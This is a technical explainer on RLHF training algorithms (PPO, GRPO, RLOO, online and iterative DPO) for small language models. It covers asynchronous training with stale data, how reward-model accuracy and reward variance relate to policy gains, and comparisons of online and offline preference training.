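$\delta_t$ measures how much better the result at token $t$ was than the value model predicted. The advantage $A_t$ adds a share of the $\delta$ values from later tokens to $\delta_t$. Huang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.95.

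Suppose the value model predicts 0.30 before the comma, 0.25 before "he" and 0.20 before "would". The reward for "would", the last token, is 0.305, so its advantage is 0.105. At "he", the reward is 0.006 and the prediction drops by 0.05, so $\delta$ is −0.044. Adding 95% of the next token's advantage, 0.105, brings the advantage of "he" to 0.056. At the comma, $\delta$ is almost zero, and the tokens after it add 0.053 to its advantage. The update makes all three tokens more probable, "would" most of all. In a 32-token summary, a prediction error at the last token contributes about a fifth as much to the first token's advantage as to the last token's.

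The update itself compares the policy with the slightly older version that generated the responses. For each token, PPO divides the new probability by the old one to get a ratio $\rho_t$, and maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A_t\big).$$

Huang and colleagues make four updates on each batch. At the first, the policy has not changed, so every ratio is 1. If that update raises the probability of "would" from 3.9% to 5.0%, its ratio becomes 1.27. Its advantage is positive, so without clipping the next update would raise it again. But the objective is flat above 1.2, so the token has no further effect until its ratio comes back down. If the same update happens to lower the comma from 2.6% to 2.0%, the comma's ratio becomes 0.77. Its advantage is also positive, so the next update should raise its probability. The minimum in the formula keeps that gradient, because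 clipping only removes gradients that would push a ratio further from 1.

This is also why developers switch off dropout, which randomly sets some of a network's internal values to zero on each pass to reduce overfitting in ordinary training. With dropout on, an unchanged policy would assign different log-probabilities to the same response in two passes. The ratios would not start at 1, clipping would affect tokens at random, and the KL penalty would be unreliable. Huang and colleagues also switch dropout off for SFT and reward-model training, for consistency.

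The value model trains at the same time, moving its predictions towards the rewards received. Its predictions are inaccurate at first because it starts as a copy of the reward model, whose outputs before the end token are mostly negative. After the four updates, the code draws 512 new posts, so a million posts give about 1,950 such steps.

### What other algorithms do with the same scores

Researchers can avoid the value model by sampling several responses to one prompt and comparing their scores. For example, the policy might write four summaries of the Reddit post about the beach date, and the reward model might score them 1.0, 0.2, −0.4 and 2.0.

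| Summary | Score | GRPO advantage | RLOO advantage | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.40 | Unused |
| 2 | 0.2 | −0.56 | −0.67 | Unused |
| 3 | −0.4 | −1.22 | −1.47 | Rejected |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.44 | 1.73 | Preferred |

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) subtracts the group's mean, 0.7, from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation, 0.9. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) subtracts the mean of the other three scores from each score. For summary 4, that mean is 0.27, which gives an advantage of 1.73. Both methods give every token in a summary the same advantage. PPO gives tokens different advantages, but the differences come from the value model's predictions and the KL penalty. In all three methods, the reward model supplies one number per summary.

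For this post, the RLOO advantages are 1.2 times the GRPO ones. If four summaries of another post had scores a tenth as far apart, the RLOO advantages would shrink to a tenth, but the GRPO advantages would stay the same. Because GRPO discards the size of the differences, a post with four nearly equal summaries can influence the policy as much as a post with one clearly better summary. If the reward model's small differences are mostly noise, GRPO magnifies that noise.

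GRPO and RLOO both discard the overall level of the scores. This loses little information, because scores for different posts are not reliably comparable, but it means the best of four terrible summaries gets a positive advantage.

The standard GRPO objective, as given in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026), averages over the tokens of each response before averaging over responses. A token in a 20-token summary therefore has twice the weight of a token in a 40-token summary with the same advantage.

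Online DPO discards the most information from the reward model. It trains on the pair 2.0 over −0.4 and ignores the two summaries in between. It also ignores the size of the gap, so 2.0 against 1.9 would give the same training pair. Because it uses only the order, it is unaffected by the scale of the reward model's scores, but it is still affected by a mistake about which summary is better. The training signal also weakens as the policy learns, because the gradient of the loss is proportional to the probability that the policy's implied preference assigns to the wrong choice. For a given pair, the gradient falls by nearly half as the implied preference for the better summary rises from 50% to 73%.

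Many online DPO experiments sample only two responses, which uses all the generated text but often yields a pair of similar quality. Noukhovitch and colleagues sampled four and kept the best and worst, which roughly doubled the average gap in score. This is about the increase one would expect by chance. If scores follow a bell curve, the average gap grows from 1.1 standard deviations with two responses to 2.1 with four. With these clearer pairs, they reached the same win rate using half the learning rate and half as many training steps, but the policy drifted further from the reference policy.

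The algorithms also apply the KL penalty in different places. PPO subtracts it from the token rewards, while RLOO normally subtracts it from each whole response's score before comparing scores. GRPO has a separate KL term in its loss, and in online DPO the penalty is already part of the loss. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that developers may have chosen GRPO's KL term because it estimates the divergence well, and overlooked that training depends on the term's gradient. Two formulas can estimate the same quantity but change the policy differently, so using the same β in PPO and GRPO does not guarantee equally strong penalties.

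### Iterative DPO

Iterative DPO collects its preference pairs in a few large rounds. In each round, the current policy writes responses to thousands of prompts, the reward model ranks the responses, and the policy trains on the resulting pairs with the ordinary DPO loss. The updated policy then writes the responses for the next round.

Take 60,000 prompts in three rounds, with 100 pairs per update. Each round has 200 updates. The first update in a round uses pairs from the current policy, but the last uses pairs from a policy that is 199 updates old. Online DPO would instead generate new pairs for each of the 600 updates. (Whether fresh responses lead to a better policy is a separate question, and a large one.)

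Working in rounds simplifies the engineering. Generation, scoring and training can run as three separate programs, so the reward model takes up no memory during training, and a researcher can look through the pairs before using them. Developers have to decide whether to replace the reference policy between rounds. If they keep the original, the penalty limits the total drift. If they replace it with the latest policy, the penalty starts each round at zero, and the drift can add up over several rounds.

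A round can also include new preference labels and a retrained reward model, as in the Llama 2 project, but the term "iterative DPO" does not imply this.

### Generating and training at the same time

In online methods, if one group of GPUs generates responses and another trains on them, each group sits idle while the other works. Using all the GPUs for both jobs is not much better, because training software is slow at generating text. Noukhovitch and colleagues found that with a 7-billion-parameter model, vLLM, a library designed for generation, produced text 12 times as fast as the usual training library.

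Asynchronous training lets both groups work at once. While the policy trains on one batch of responses, a recent copy of it generates the next. By the time the trainer uses that batch, the policy has changed, so the responses are stale, meaning they come from a slightly older version.

Noukhovitch and colleagues measured how much staleness matters by introducing it deliberately. They trained Pythia models on the Reddit summarisation task, starting with a policy and a reward model of 410 million parameters each. In place of human judgement, they used the largest reward model from Huang and colleagues' project to relabel the training comparisons and to measure how often a policy's summaries beat the human-written ones. Before RLHF, the 410-million-parameter policy's summaries won 25% of the time.

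In each run, the policy repeatedly generated N batches of 512 responses and was then updated once on each batch, so when N was 1, every update used fresh responses. When N was 64, the policy had already been updated 63 times before it trained on the last batch. Each run had 256 updates, so at this setting the policy generated new responses only four times, and Online DPO was in effect iterative DPO with four rounds.

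PPO's win rate was highest with fresh data, almost as high with N at 2, and lower as N grew further. At every level of staleness, however, PPO drifted the same distance from the SFT model to reach a given win rate. Stale data therefore seemed to slow PPO's progress, and it is unclear whether a longer run would have caught up.

The losses differed sharply in how much staleness they tolerated. PPO performed best on fresh data, but PPO and RLOO both lost much of their performance as N rose, even though Noukhovitch and colleagues had modified RLOO to make it more robust. Online DPO did slightly better than PPO and RLOO at N = 4, with a higher win rate at a lower KL, and it was the only method that still learned a reasonable amount at N = 64.

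One possible reason is that online DPO used two responses per prompt, while PPO and RLOO used one. To test this, Noukhovitch and colleagues also sampled two responses and ran ordinary supervised training on the better one. That method was not robust to stale data either. They suggest that online DPO is robust because it compares a good response with a bad one. The result fits this explanation, but the DPO loss also keeps the policy close to the reference policy in its own way, and the experiment didn't separate the two effects.

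Larger policies tolerated higher values of N. With online DPO and a 410-million-parameter policy, the runs with N at 16 and 32 ended far from the best combinations of win rate and drift. With a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, even the worst run, with N at 64, ended close to them. Making the reward model larger did not have this effect, though it reduced overoptimisation. Testing asynchronous training only on the smallest policy may therefore make it seem riskier than it is.

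### How much time it saves

Real asynchronous training can work with much less staleness than these tests used. Noukhovitch and colleagues kept the responses just one step old. At 410 million, 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters, asynchronous online DPO matched the synchronous version in win rate and drift, and at the largest size it was 25% faster on four A100 GPUs. But only the asynchronous runs used vLLM to generate text, so part of the speedup came from that library.

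A test with Llama 3.1 8B is fairer because the synchronous and asynchronous versions both used one H100 for vLLM and seven for training. Noukhovitch and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 10,000 human-written examples, trained a reward model on preferences from GPT-4o, and then ran online DPO. GPT-4o also judged the results against human-written answers. The synchronous and asynchronous policies each won 57.2% of comparisons, while the SFT model won 31.8%. With PPO, the synchronous policy won 53.0% and the asynchronous one 52.6%. A single step of staleness seems to do little harm, even with PPO, which performs badly when the data is more stale.

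The paper gives two sets of run times for the online DPO experiment. In one table, asynchronous training reduces the time from 230 to 142 minutes, and in another from 213 to 154. The detailed timings fit the second table. Generating a batch took 21 seconds and training on it took 33, so a synchronous step took 54 seconds. Perfect overlap would have reduced a step to 33 seconds, but an asynchronous step took 39. Noukhovitch and colleagues attribute the extra 6 seconds to Python, which lets only one thread run at a time, and to copying the updated policy to the generating GPU.

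If training and generation take different amounts of time, one group of GPUs still sits idle. When training is slower, the generator can write four responses per prompt instead of two, as in the best-and-worst experiment. With this change, the 2.8-billion-parameter model trained about 2.5 times as fast as in the synchronous version. When generation is slower, the trainer can reuse each batch for two or three updates, which raised the win rate per generated response at 410 million and 1 billion parameters. Both changes increased the drift from the SFT model.

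### Later results on stale data

Noukhovitch and colleagues varied staleness at a fixed learning rate, while Song and colleagues varied both. Song and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on 7,500 maths problems with GRPO, and refreshed the generating copy of the policy every 8, 16 or 32 updates. They used no reward model and gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. In some runs the reward rose and then collapsed. The table shows the update at which it collapsed, and the pattern was identical for the two model sizes.

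| Learning rate | Refresh every 8 updates | Every 16 | Every 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 0.0000005 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 0.0000002 | Stable | 160 | 160 |
| 0.0000001 | Stable | Stable | 320 |

Whether a run collapsed depended on the learning rate multiplied by the refresh interval, so doubling the interval meant roughly halving the learning rate to avoid collapse. This makes sense because a policy that takes smaller steps stays similar to its older copy for more steps. Among the runs that collapsed, the learning rate alone determined when they did. Song and colleagues could only date a collapse to a refresh, so the times in the last column are multiples of 32 and the match between columns is less exact than it looks. They used one seed for most settings, but three seeds gave the same collapse times for the 3-billion-parameter model with a refresh every 32 updates.

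A lower learning rate can delay a collapse without preventing it. At the lowest rate in the table, with a refresh every 32 updates, a researcher who stopped after 300 updates would have reported a stable run. Slightly lower rates prevented the collapse, at least for the 1,400 updates that Song and colleagues ran.

Song and colleagues' boundary does not carry over to other experiments. In Noukhovitch and colleagues' experiment, online DPO still learned with N at 64 and a starting learning rate of 0.000003, although the product of rate and interval was 60 times the lowest one that caused a collapse in Song and colleagues' runs. The loss, reward, task and models all differed, and any of them could matter. In an experiment with Qwen3-8B, the collapse time also depended on the learning rate, but at each rate that caused a collapse, the run lasted twice as long as the Llama runs.

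Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer a different diagnosis in *Stable Asynchrony*. To correct for stale data, an algorithm can weight each response by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the older one. As the two policies move apart, a few responses get very large weights. If four responses have weights of 10, 1, 1 and 1, the update is about as noisy as one based on 1.6 equally weighted responses. Their method lowers the learning rate whenever this effective number of responses drops, and they report stable training with responses up to 128 steps old. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports that a loss designed for stale data equals or beats GRPO on competition maths and programming. So the limits that Noukhovitch and colleagues found for PPO and RLOO probably come from those losses rather than from old data in general. Neither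 result shows what happens with a reward model trained on human preferences, which can become less accurate as the policy changes.

Lambert describes recent recipes for tool-using models that drop the KL penalty to the reference policy and instead ignore tokens on which the training policy has moved too far from the copy that generated them. In one project, a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the developers left it out of the final version. He points out that rewards from checkable answers are much harder to exploit than a reward model's scores. These recipes are therefore weak evidence for dropping the penalty in RLHF with a small learned reward model, which doesn't have checkable rewards.

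## How good must a small reward model be, and must it match the policy?

Researchers usually evaluate a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out preference pairs in which it gives the preferred response the higher score. *RewardBench* (2024) introduced a public leaderboard based on this measure. Its prompts cover chat, reasoning and safety, and each comes with a chosen and a rejected response.

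A more accurate reward model often doesn't train a better policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after RLHF. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters with 13 reward models each. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's improvement stayed below 0.4, and in some settings it was negative. They measured accuracy on the same prompts they used to train the policies, so unfamiliar prompts cannot explain the result.

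### A perfect ranking with tiny gaps

Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, but RLOO and PPO also use the size of the gap. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, argue that a reward model must also separate the responses that the current policy actually writes. They measure this separation as reward variance, which for a prompt $x$ is

$$\text{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big],$$

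or half the average squared gap between two responses sampled from the policy.

Suppose the policy is equally likely to write any of four summaries of the beach-date post. The narrow reward model ranks them perfectly but gives them nearly equal scores. The wide reward model swaps the best two, so it ranks five of the six pairs correctly, an accuracy of 83%.

| Summary | True quality | Narrow score | Wide score | Narrow, GRPO advantage | Wide, GRPO advantage |
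|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.03 | 2 | 1.34 | 0.45 |
| B | 2 | 0.02 | 3 | 0.45 | 1.34 |
| C | 1 | 0.01 | 1 | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| D | 0 | 0.00 | 0 | −1.34 | −1.34 |

The wide model's reward variance is 1.25, which is 10,000 times the narrow model's. With plain policy gradient, which weights each summary by its score minus the average score, a small update with the wide model raises average true quality 80 times as much as one with the narrow model.

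With a KL penalty, more training would not fully close the gap. At β = 0.05, the best policy under the narrow model still writes summary A only 33% of the time, and its average quality rises from 1.5 to 1.75. The best policy under the wide model nearly always writes summary B, which has a quality of 2. Without a penalty, the narrow model would eventually produce the better policy, because that policy would converge to always writing A.

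Razin and colleagues prove more generally that, whatever the reward model's accuracy, the time a policy needs to improve by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the average reward variance raised to the power −1/3. They also show that, for a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each response, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with an almost completely inaccurate one can be fast if it scores one good response clearly higher than all others.

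The variance also depends on the policy. A reward model that distinguishes only between responses a policy never generates gives that policy no training signal, though it might work well for another policy.

### Testing the argument on Pythia

Razin and colleagues tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy. They used ArmoRM, an open 8-billion-parameter reward model, as the gold reward model, a stand-in for true human preference. They trained five reward models on its labels, using different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They made a sixth by multiplying the gold model's scores by 0.001 on half of the prompts, which keeps every ranking correct but nearly erases the gaps between scores on those prompts.

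| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half and half | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold model with reduced gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold model | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

They rescaled every reward model so that its scores had the same overall spread. The variance in the table is therefore the share of that spread due to differences between responses to the same prompt. The rest comes from differences between prompts, which cannot help the policy choose a response.

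The perfectly accurate model with reduced gaps raised the gold score much more slowly than the less accurate ones. For the first couple of epochs, one of the trained models worked better than the gold model. After one epoch, the correlation with the gain in gold score was 0.83 for reward variance and −0.51 for accuracy on UltraFeedback responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

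These correlations come from only six reward models, one of them deliberately built to be accurate but slow. In four repeats with a 1-billion-parameter policy, the correlation for reward variance was between 0.26 and 0.41, so the strongest evidence comes from a single setting. Accuracy still matters in longer runs. The gold score levelled off sooner with the trained reward models, and it can eventually fall. At a given gold score, a policy trained with a more accurate reward model had usually drifted less from its starting point.

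### Does the argument survive GRPO?

GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so it ignores the size of the reward gaps. This reverses the result in the worked case, and the narrow model improves the policy 25% faster than the wide one. In the last two columns of the first table, both models produce the same set of advantages, but the wide model gives the largest one to the wrong summary.

GRPO would also undo nearly all of the scaling that made the gold model slow in the Pythia experiment, but Razin and colleagues did not run GRPO with that model. So the strictest form of their claim about perfect reward models applies to algorithms that use the raw gaps between rewards, such as RLOO.

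If all the sampled responses to a prompt get the same score, their advantages are all zero and GRPO gets no training signal from that prompt. When the scores differ only slightly, GRPO magnifies the gaps, including those that come from the reward model's mistakes. It is most important for GRPO that the reward model ranks the policy's own responses correctly, and accuracy on other models' responses may not show whether it does.

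Razin and colleagues ran both algorithms with four public reward models. The table shows the average gain in gold score over three runs, with each reward model's RewardBench score in brackets.

| Policy and algorithm | GRM-Gemma 2B (88.4) | GRM-Llama 3B (90.9) | RM-Tulu 8B (74.5) | RM-Gemma 2B (65.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B SFT, RLOO | 0.176 | 0.148 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Pythia 1B SFT, GRPO | 0.131 | 0.067 | 0.101 | 0.080 |
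| Llama 3.2 1B SFT, RLOO | 0.280 | 0.278 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama 3.2 1B SFT, GRPO | 0.290 | 0.281 | 0.274 | 0.279 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, RLOO | 0.105 | 0.124 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, GRPO | 0.150 | 0.159 | 0.139 | 0.140 |

With RLOO, a different reward model worked best for each policy. With GRPO, the choice of reward model hardly mattered for the Llama SFT policy, where the differences were no larger than the variation between runs. It still mattered a great deal for Pythia, and GRM-Gemma remained the best. GRM-Llama, the highest-ranked of these reward models on the leaderboard, improved Pythia about half as much. Neither accuracy nor reward variance explains this gap, because the two models were equally accurate on Pythia's own responses and GRM-Llama had the higher reward variance.

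Shang and colleagues used RLOO for their main experiments but report similar results with GRPO. Differences in the size of the reward gaps therefore do not seem to fully explain the weak link between reward model accuracy and policy quality.

### Mistakes that do no harm

Accuracy also counts every wrong ranking equally. Suppose a reward model's scores for the policy's responses to a prompt average 0.3, and it scores a preferred response −0.5 and a rejected one −0.2. The ranking is wrong, but both scores are below average, so training will usually make both responses less likely.

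Some reward model mistakes can help, according to Shang and colleagues. In one of their simulations, the best response has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and all the others have −1. If the policy starts out much more likely to write the mediocre response, it first concentrates on that response and then stalls, because it rarely samples anything better. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre response −1 leads the policy directly to the best one.

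They therefore propose a harm-aware accuracy, which ignores a wrong ranking if every rejected response scores below the policy's average. It usually predicted the outcome of training better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with that outcome also stayed below 0.4. It has to be computed separately for each policy, so it cannot produce a single leaderboard for all policies. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests reward models on individual users' preferences, claims a much closer match with PPO results than other benchmarks, though for that narrower purpose.

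### Selecting responses and training a policy

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin et al., 2025) is a harder successor to the original RewardBench. It has 1,865 prompts covering factuality, precise instructions, maths, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. About 70% are real chatbot queries that had not appeared in earlier benchmarks. For most prompts, the reward model must score the one correct response above three wrong ones, so guessing gives 25% accuracy, compared with 50% on the original. Leading models score about 20 points lower than they did on the original.

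Malik and colleagues first compared the benchmark scores with results from best-of-n selection, in which a policy writes several responses and the reward model picks one. Tülu 3 8B SFT, a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on published data, wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven standard tests. Across 113 reward models, the correlation between the benchmark score and the quality of the chosen responses was 0.87. Accuracy is a natural measure here because picking the best of 16 responses depends only on how the reward model ranks them.

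They then trained the same policy by PPO with 17 reward models. Before PPO, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests of skills such as maths and coding. The table shows six of the runs. Skywork is another public preference dataset.

| Reward model's starting point | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
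| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu, with flipped labels | 42.0 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

For Tülu reward models trained on Tülu preference data, a score of about 50 was enough. Nine such models scored between 49.8 and 68.7, but the policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. DPO on the same data gave 60.3. Policies got worse quickly when the reward model scored below 50, and one that scored 6.1 lowered the policy's score to 38.0. Ivison and colleagues had also found that larger reward models improved their policies only unevenly.

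The reward model with the highest benchmark score was the best at selecting responses but nearly useless for PPO. Among the 14 reward models that scored above 49, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result works out at about −0.72. This figure depends heavily on which models Malik and colleagues chose to include, but it shows that reward models with top benchmark scores can be poor choices for PPO.

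### Does the reward model need the policy's lineage?

Malik and colleagues conclude that the reward model should start from the same model line as the policy. The comparison with Tülu preferences supports this, since the training data stayed the same. Reward models that started from Tülu SFT and scored about 60 on the benchmark produced policies that scored between 59.5 and 60.3, while the one that started from Llama Instruct produced a policy that scored 56.4. With both datasets, the difference was 5 to 6 points, and it persisted when Malik and colleagues weakened the KL penalty.

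However, the experiment did not test different model families, because Tülu 3 and Llama Instruct both come from the Llama 3.1 8B base model and use the same tokeniser. Malik and colleagues avoided reward models with other tokenisers because they complicate the code. If two fine-tuned versions of one base model can be this incompatible, a reward model from another family might be even less compatible with the policy.

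The results from Razin and colleagues suggest that a reward model need not come from the same family as the policy. Their Pythia policy improved with every reward model they compared, and none of those reward models was from the Pythia family. Gemma reward models also improved the Llama policies, usually by only a little less than the best Llama-based one did. These policies were much smaller than those in the other experiment, the runs were short, and another reward model judged the results, so the two experiments don't directly contradict each other.

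It is also unclear why lineage would matter. In a separate test with 977 prompts, Malik and colleagues found that reward models give slightly higher scores to text written by their own base model. If the policy comes from a different base model, the reward model might pull it towards the style of the reward model's base instead of rewarding the policy's better answers. That would fit the PPO results, but nobody has shown that it caused them.

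A result in *R-Align* (2026) raises the same question for generative reward models, which write out a judgement instead of producing only a score. The paper used each of two such models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, to train a Qwen3-8B policy. The two reward models had performed about equally well on three benchmarks, and the reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy's performance on outside tests kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B. Qwen3-14B is from the same family as the policy, but it also differs from RRM-32B in size and training, so lineage is only one possible explanation.

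### Better data for small reward models

Much better preference data has made small reward models more competitive. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained eight of them, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on 26 million preference pairs selected from a pool of 40 million. They used the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, so the improvement did not come from a new training method.

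The selection began with people checking a small set of pairs, using search engines and other tools. Language models then labelled more pairs, using similar human-checked examples as a guide. The researchers trained a reward model on these labels and tested it on the human-checked pairs. For each pair it got wrong, they fetched up to eight similar pairs for labelling. If it was right but gave the correct choice a probability of only 73%, they fetched up to three. After eight rounds they had about a million pairs. They selected the rest automatically, largely by whether existing labels agreed with the reward models trained so far.

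| Reward model | Average of seven benchmarks | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 70.9 | 61.3 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 3.2 1B | 72.3 | 64.3 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 1.7B | 75.2 | 68.3 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 4B | 77.8 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 8B | 79.3 | 78.2 |
| Earlier Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 69.1 | 71.8 |
| Earlier Skywork, Gemma 2 27B | 71.2 | 75.3 |
| INF-ORM, Llama 3.1 70B | 73.8 | 76.5 |

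On average across the seven benchmarks, the 0.6-billion-parameter model beats the previous 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model beats the best earlier open model, which has 70 billion. But the 1.7B model wins on only five of the seven, losing to the 70B model by about 5 points on the original RewardBench and 8 on RewardBench 2. A model needs about 4 billion parameters to come close to the 70B model on RewardBench 2.

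Larger reward models score higher, but changing the training data can help more. When Malik and colleagues trained reward models on the same data, going from 8 to 70 billion parameters added 3 to 4 points on RewardBench 2. A Skywork-V2 model built on Llama 3.1 8B scores 84.1 on the same benchmark, 12 points above the earlier Skywork model of the same size. Liu and colleagues credit both the quality and the quantity of the new data. The Skywork-V2 models built on Qwen3 also use a newer base model, so not all of their lead over older reward models comes from the data.

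The 0.6B model scores 61.3 on RewardBench 2, well above the score beyond which PPO results stopped improving for the Tülu policy. This is encouraging for small experiments, but the threshold came from reward models that matched the policy's lineage and training prompts, and a downloaded reward model may match neither.

### Training a small reward model or borrowing a larger one

For a 1-billion-parameter policy trained without a value model, replacing a 1-billion-parameter reward model with an 8-billion-parameter one adds about 14 GB of memory, so the run still fits on one H100. PPO would need 162 GB if the value model starts as a copy of the larger reward model, but only 50 GB if it starts from the small SFT model. Scoring with the larger reward model also takes more computation, though each response needs only one pass.

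Training a reward model the same size as the policy requires preference data and another training run, but it lets the researcher start from the policy's SFT model, choose the data and retrain with different seeds. The experiment then tests the whole RLHF pipeline at that size, including the small reward model's mistakes. A same-size reward model is the better choice for studying how those mistakes affect the policy, or for reproducing work in which both models were small.

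Using a larger reward model trained by someone else tests what a small policy can learn from feedback it could not have produced itself. This setup suits comparisons of training algorithms, because a weak reward model could hide a real difference between them. But a good result does not show that RLHF works with 1-billion-parameter models alone, since the policy learnt from a larger model's scores. The reward model was also trained on preference data that the researcher did not choose and may not be able to inspect.

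Malik and colleagues advise using a leading reward model's recipe to train a new one from the policy's own lineage, instead of downloading the leading model. A larger reward model from the same family is a possible compromise, and the successful run in *R-Align* used one. Either kind is worth testing on the policy's own responses before training the policy. Razin and colleagues used 500 prompts with ten responses each, which is enough to show whether the scores separate the responses. Checking whether the scores also rank the responses correctly requires labels from people or a stronger model.

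## Does feedback during training beat a fixed preference dataset?

Offline DPO avoids the work of choosing, training and checking a reward model. That work is worthwhile only if scoring new responses during training leads to a better policy. It may not, because the reward model often learns from the same comparisons that DPO would use, in which case its scores add no new information about what people want.

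### What a fixed dataset leaves out

The argument for online feedback is that as the policy changes, a fixed dataset covers less of what it writes. Suppose the SFT model writes summary A of the beach-date post 10% of the time, summary B 10% of the time, and other summaries 80% of the time. (Real probabilities for a whole summary are far smaller.) The labeller prefers B. Offline DPO might lower B to 5% and A to 0.5%. B is now ten times as probable as A, so with β at 0.1 the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.58. But the policy now writes B less often, and 94.5% of the time it writes summaries that no labeller has compared. With online feedback, the policy would soon sample some of those summaries and the reward model would score them.

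Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) observed this pattern in practice in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. The probability of the dataset's preferred responses fell in all their runs, and fell furthest with offline training. The offline policies became better at telling preferred responses from rejected ones, often by making both less likely but lowering the probability of the rejected ones more.

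Offline training is simpler and takes less compute. Researchers can inspect the data in advance and train every method on the same pairs. It also uses no live reward model whose mistakes the policy can exploit. This protection is only partial, since Tang and colleagues found that win rates eventually fell with offline training too.

DPO is also only one of several offline methods. In *Explicit Preference Optimization*, Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) acknowledge evidence that online training often does better but argue that offline methods still deserve study. They prove, under mild assumptions, that when DPO and similar losses improve the policy on prompts where the reference policy is poor, they also move it away from the ideal on prompts where the reference policy was already ideal. Their alternative offline loss beat DPO on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, with GPT-4 as the judge.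 Results showing that online training beats offline DPO may therefore be weak evidence about how a better offline loss would perform.

### Online AI feedback on PaLM 2

In 2024, Guo and colleagues compared online and offline DPO using PaLM 2, a proprietary Google model family. The policy was PaLM 2-XS, the extra-small version. For online DPO, it generated two responses to each prompt, and the much larger PaLM 2-L chose between them. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results so that order would not affect the choice. Offline DPO used existing human comparisons. Human raters then compared the best policy from each method.

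| Task | Online DPO wins | Tie | Offline DPO wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% |
| Helpfulness | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% |
| Harmlessness | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% |

Online DPO won clearly, but the reason could have been fresher responses, more labels, or a better labeller. Its responses came from the current policy. Each update used 128 new pairs, so online DPO had trained on 448,000 different pairs after 3,500 updates. Offline DPO's win rate on the summaries dropped sharply at that point. If offline DPO used Stiennon and colleagues' 64,832 comparisons, it had gone through them about seven times by then. Online DPO's labels also came from PaLM 2-L instead of people.

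The choice of annotator made a large difference. Guo and colleagues repeated the summarisation experiment with smaller annotator models and used Gemini Pro, another Google model, as the judge. Online DPO beat offline DPO 82.1% of the time with PaLM 2-L as the annotator, but only 46.7% of the time with PaLM 2-S and 35.8% with PaLM 2-XS. When the annotator was the same size as the policy, fresh responses and plentiful labels were not enough to beat the human dataset.

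On the helpfulness task, however, a PaLM 2-S policy trained with the smaller PaLM 2-XS as its annotator beat offline DPO 59.4% of the time. Online feedback from a weak annotator can still help, depending on the task and perhaps on the policy.

Guo and colleagues also ran online DPO with a reward model trained on AI labels. The resulting policy won less than 30% of comparisons with the policy trained directly on PaLM 2-L's choices. They suggest that the frozen reward model became less accurate on the policy's responses as the policy changed. It may also have been a poor substitute for PaLM 2-L from the start. Most open experiments use a reward model, so either problem could affect them.

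A language model can also score responses instead of choosing between two. *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI scores agreed with human judgements more often than AI choices did. Its method, which uses the scores to weight ordinary supervised training, beat both online AI feedback and online RLHF in the paper's tests.

### Open models and different labellers

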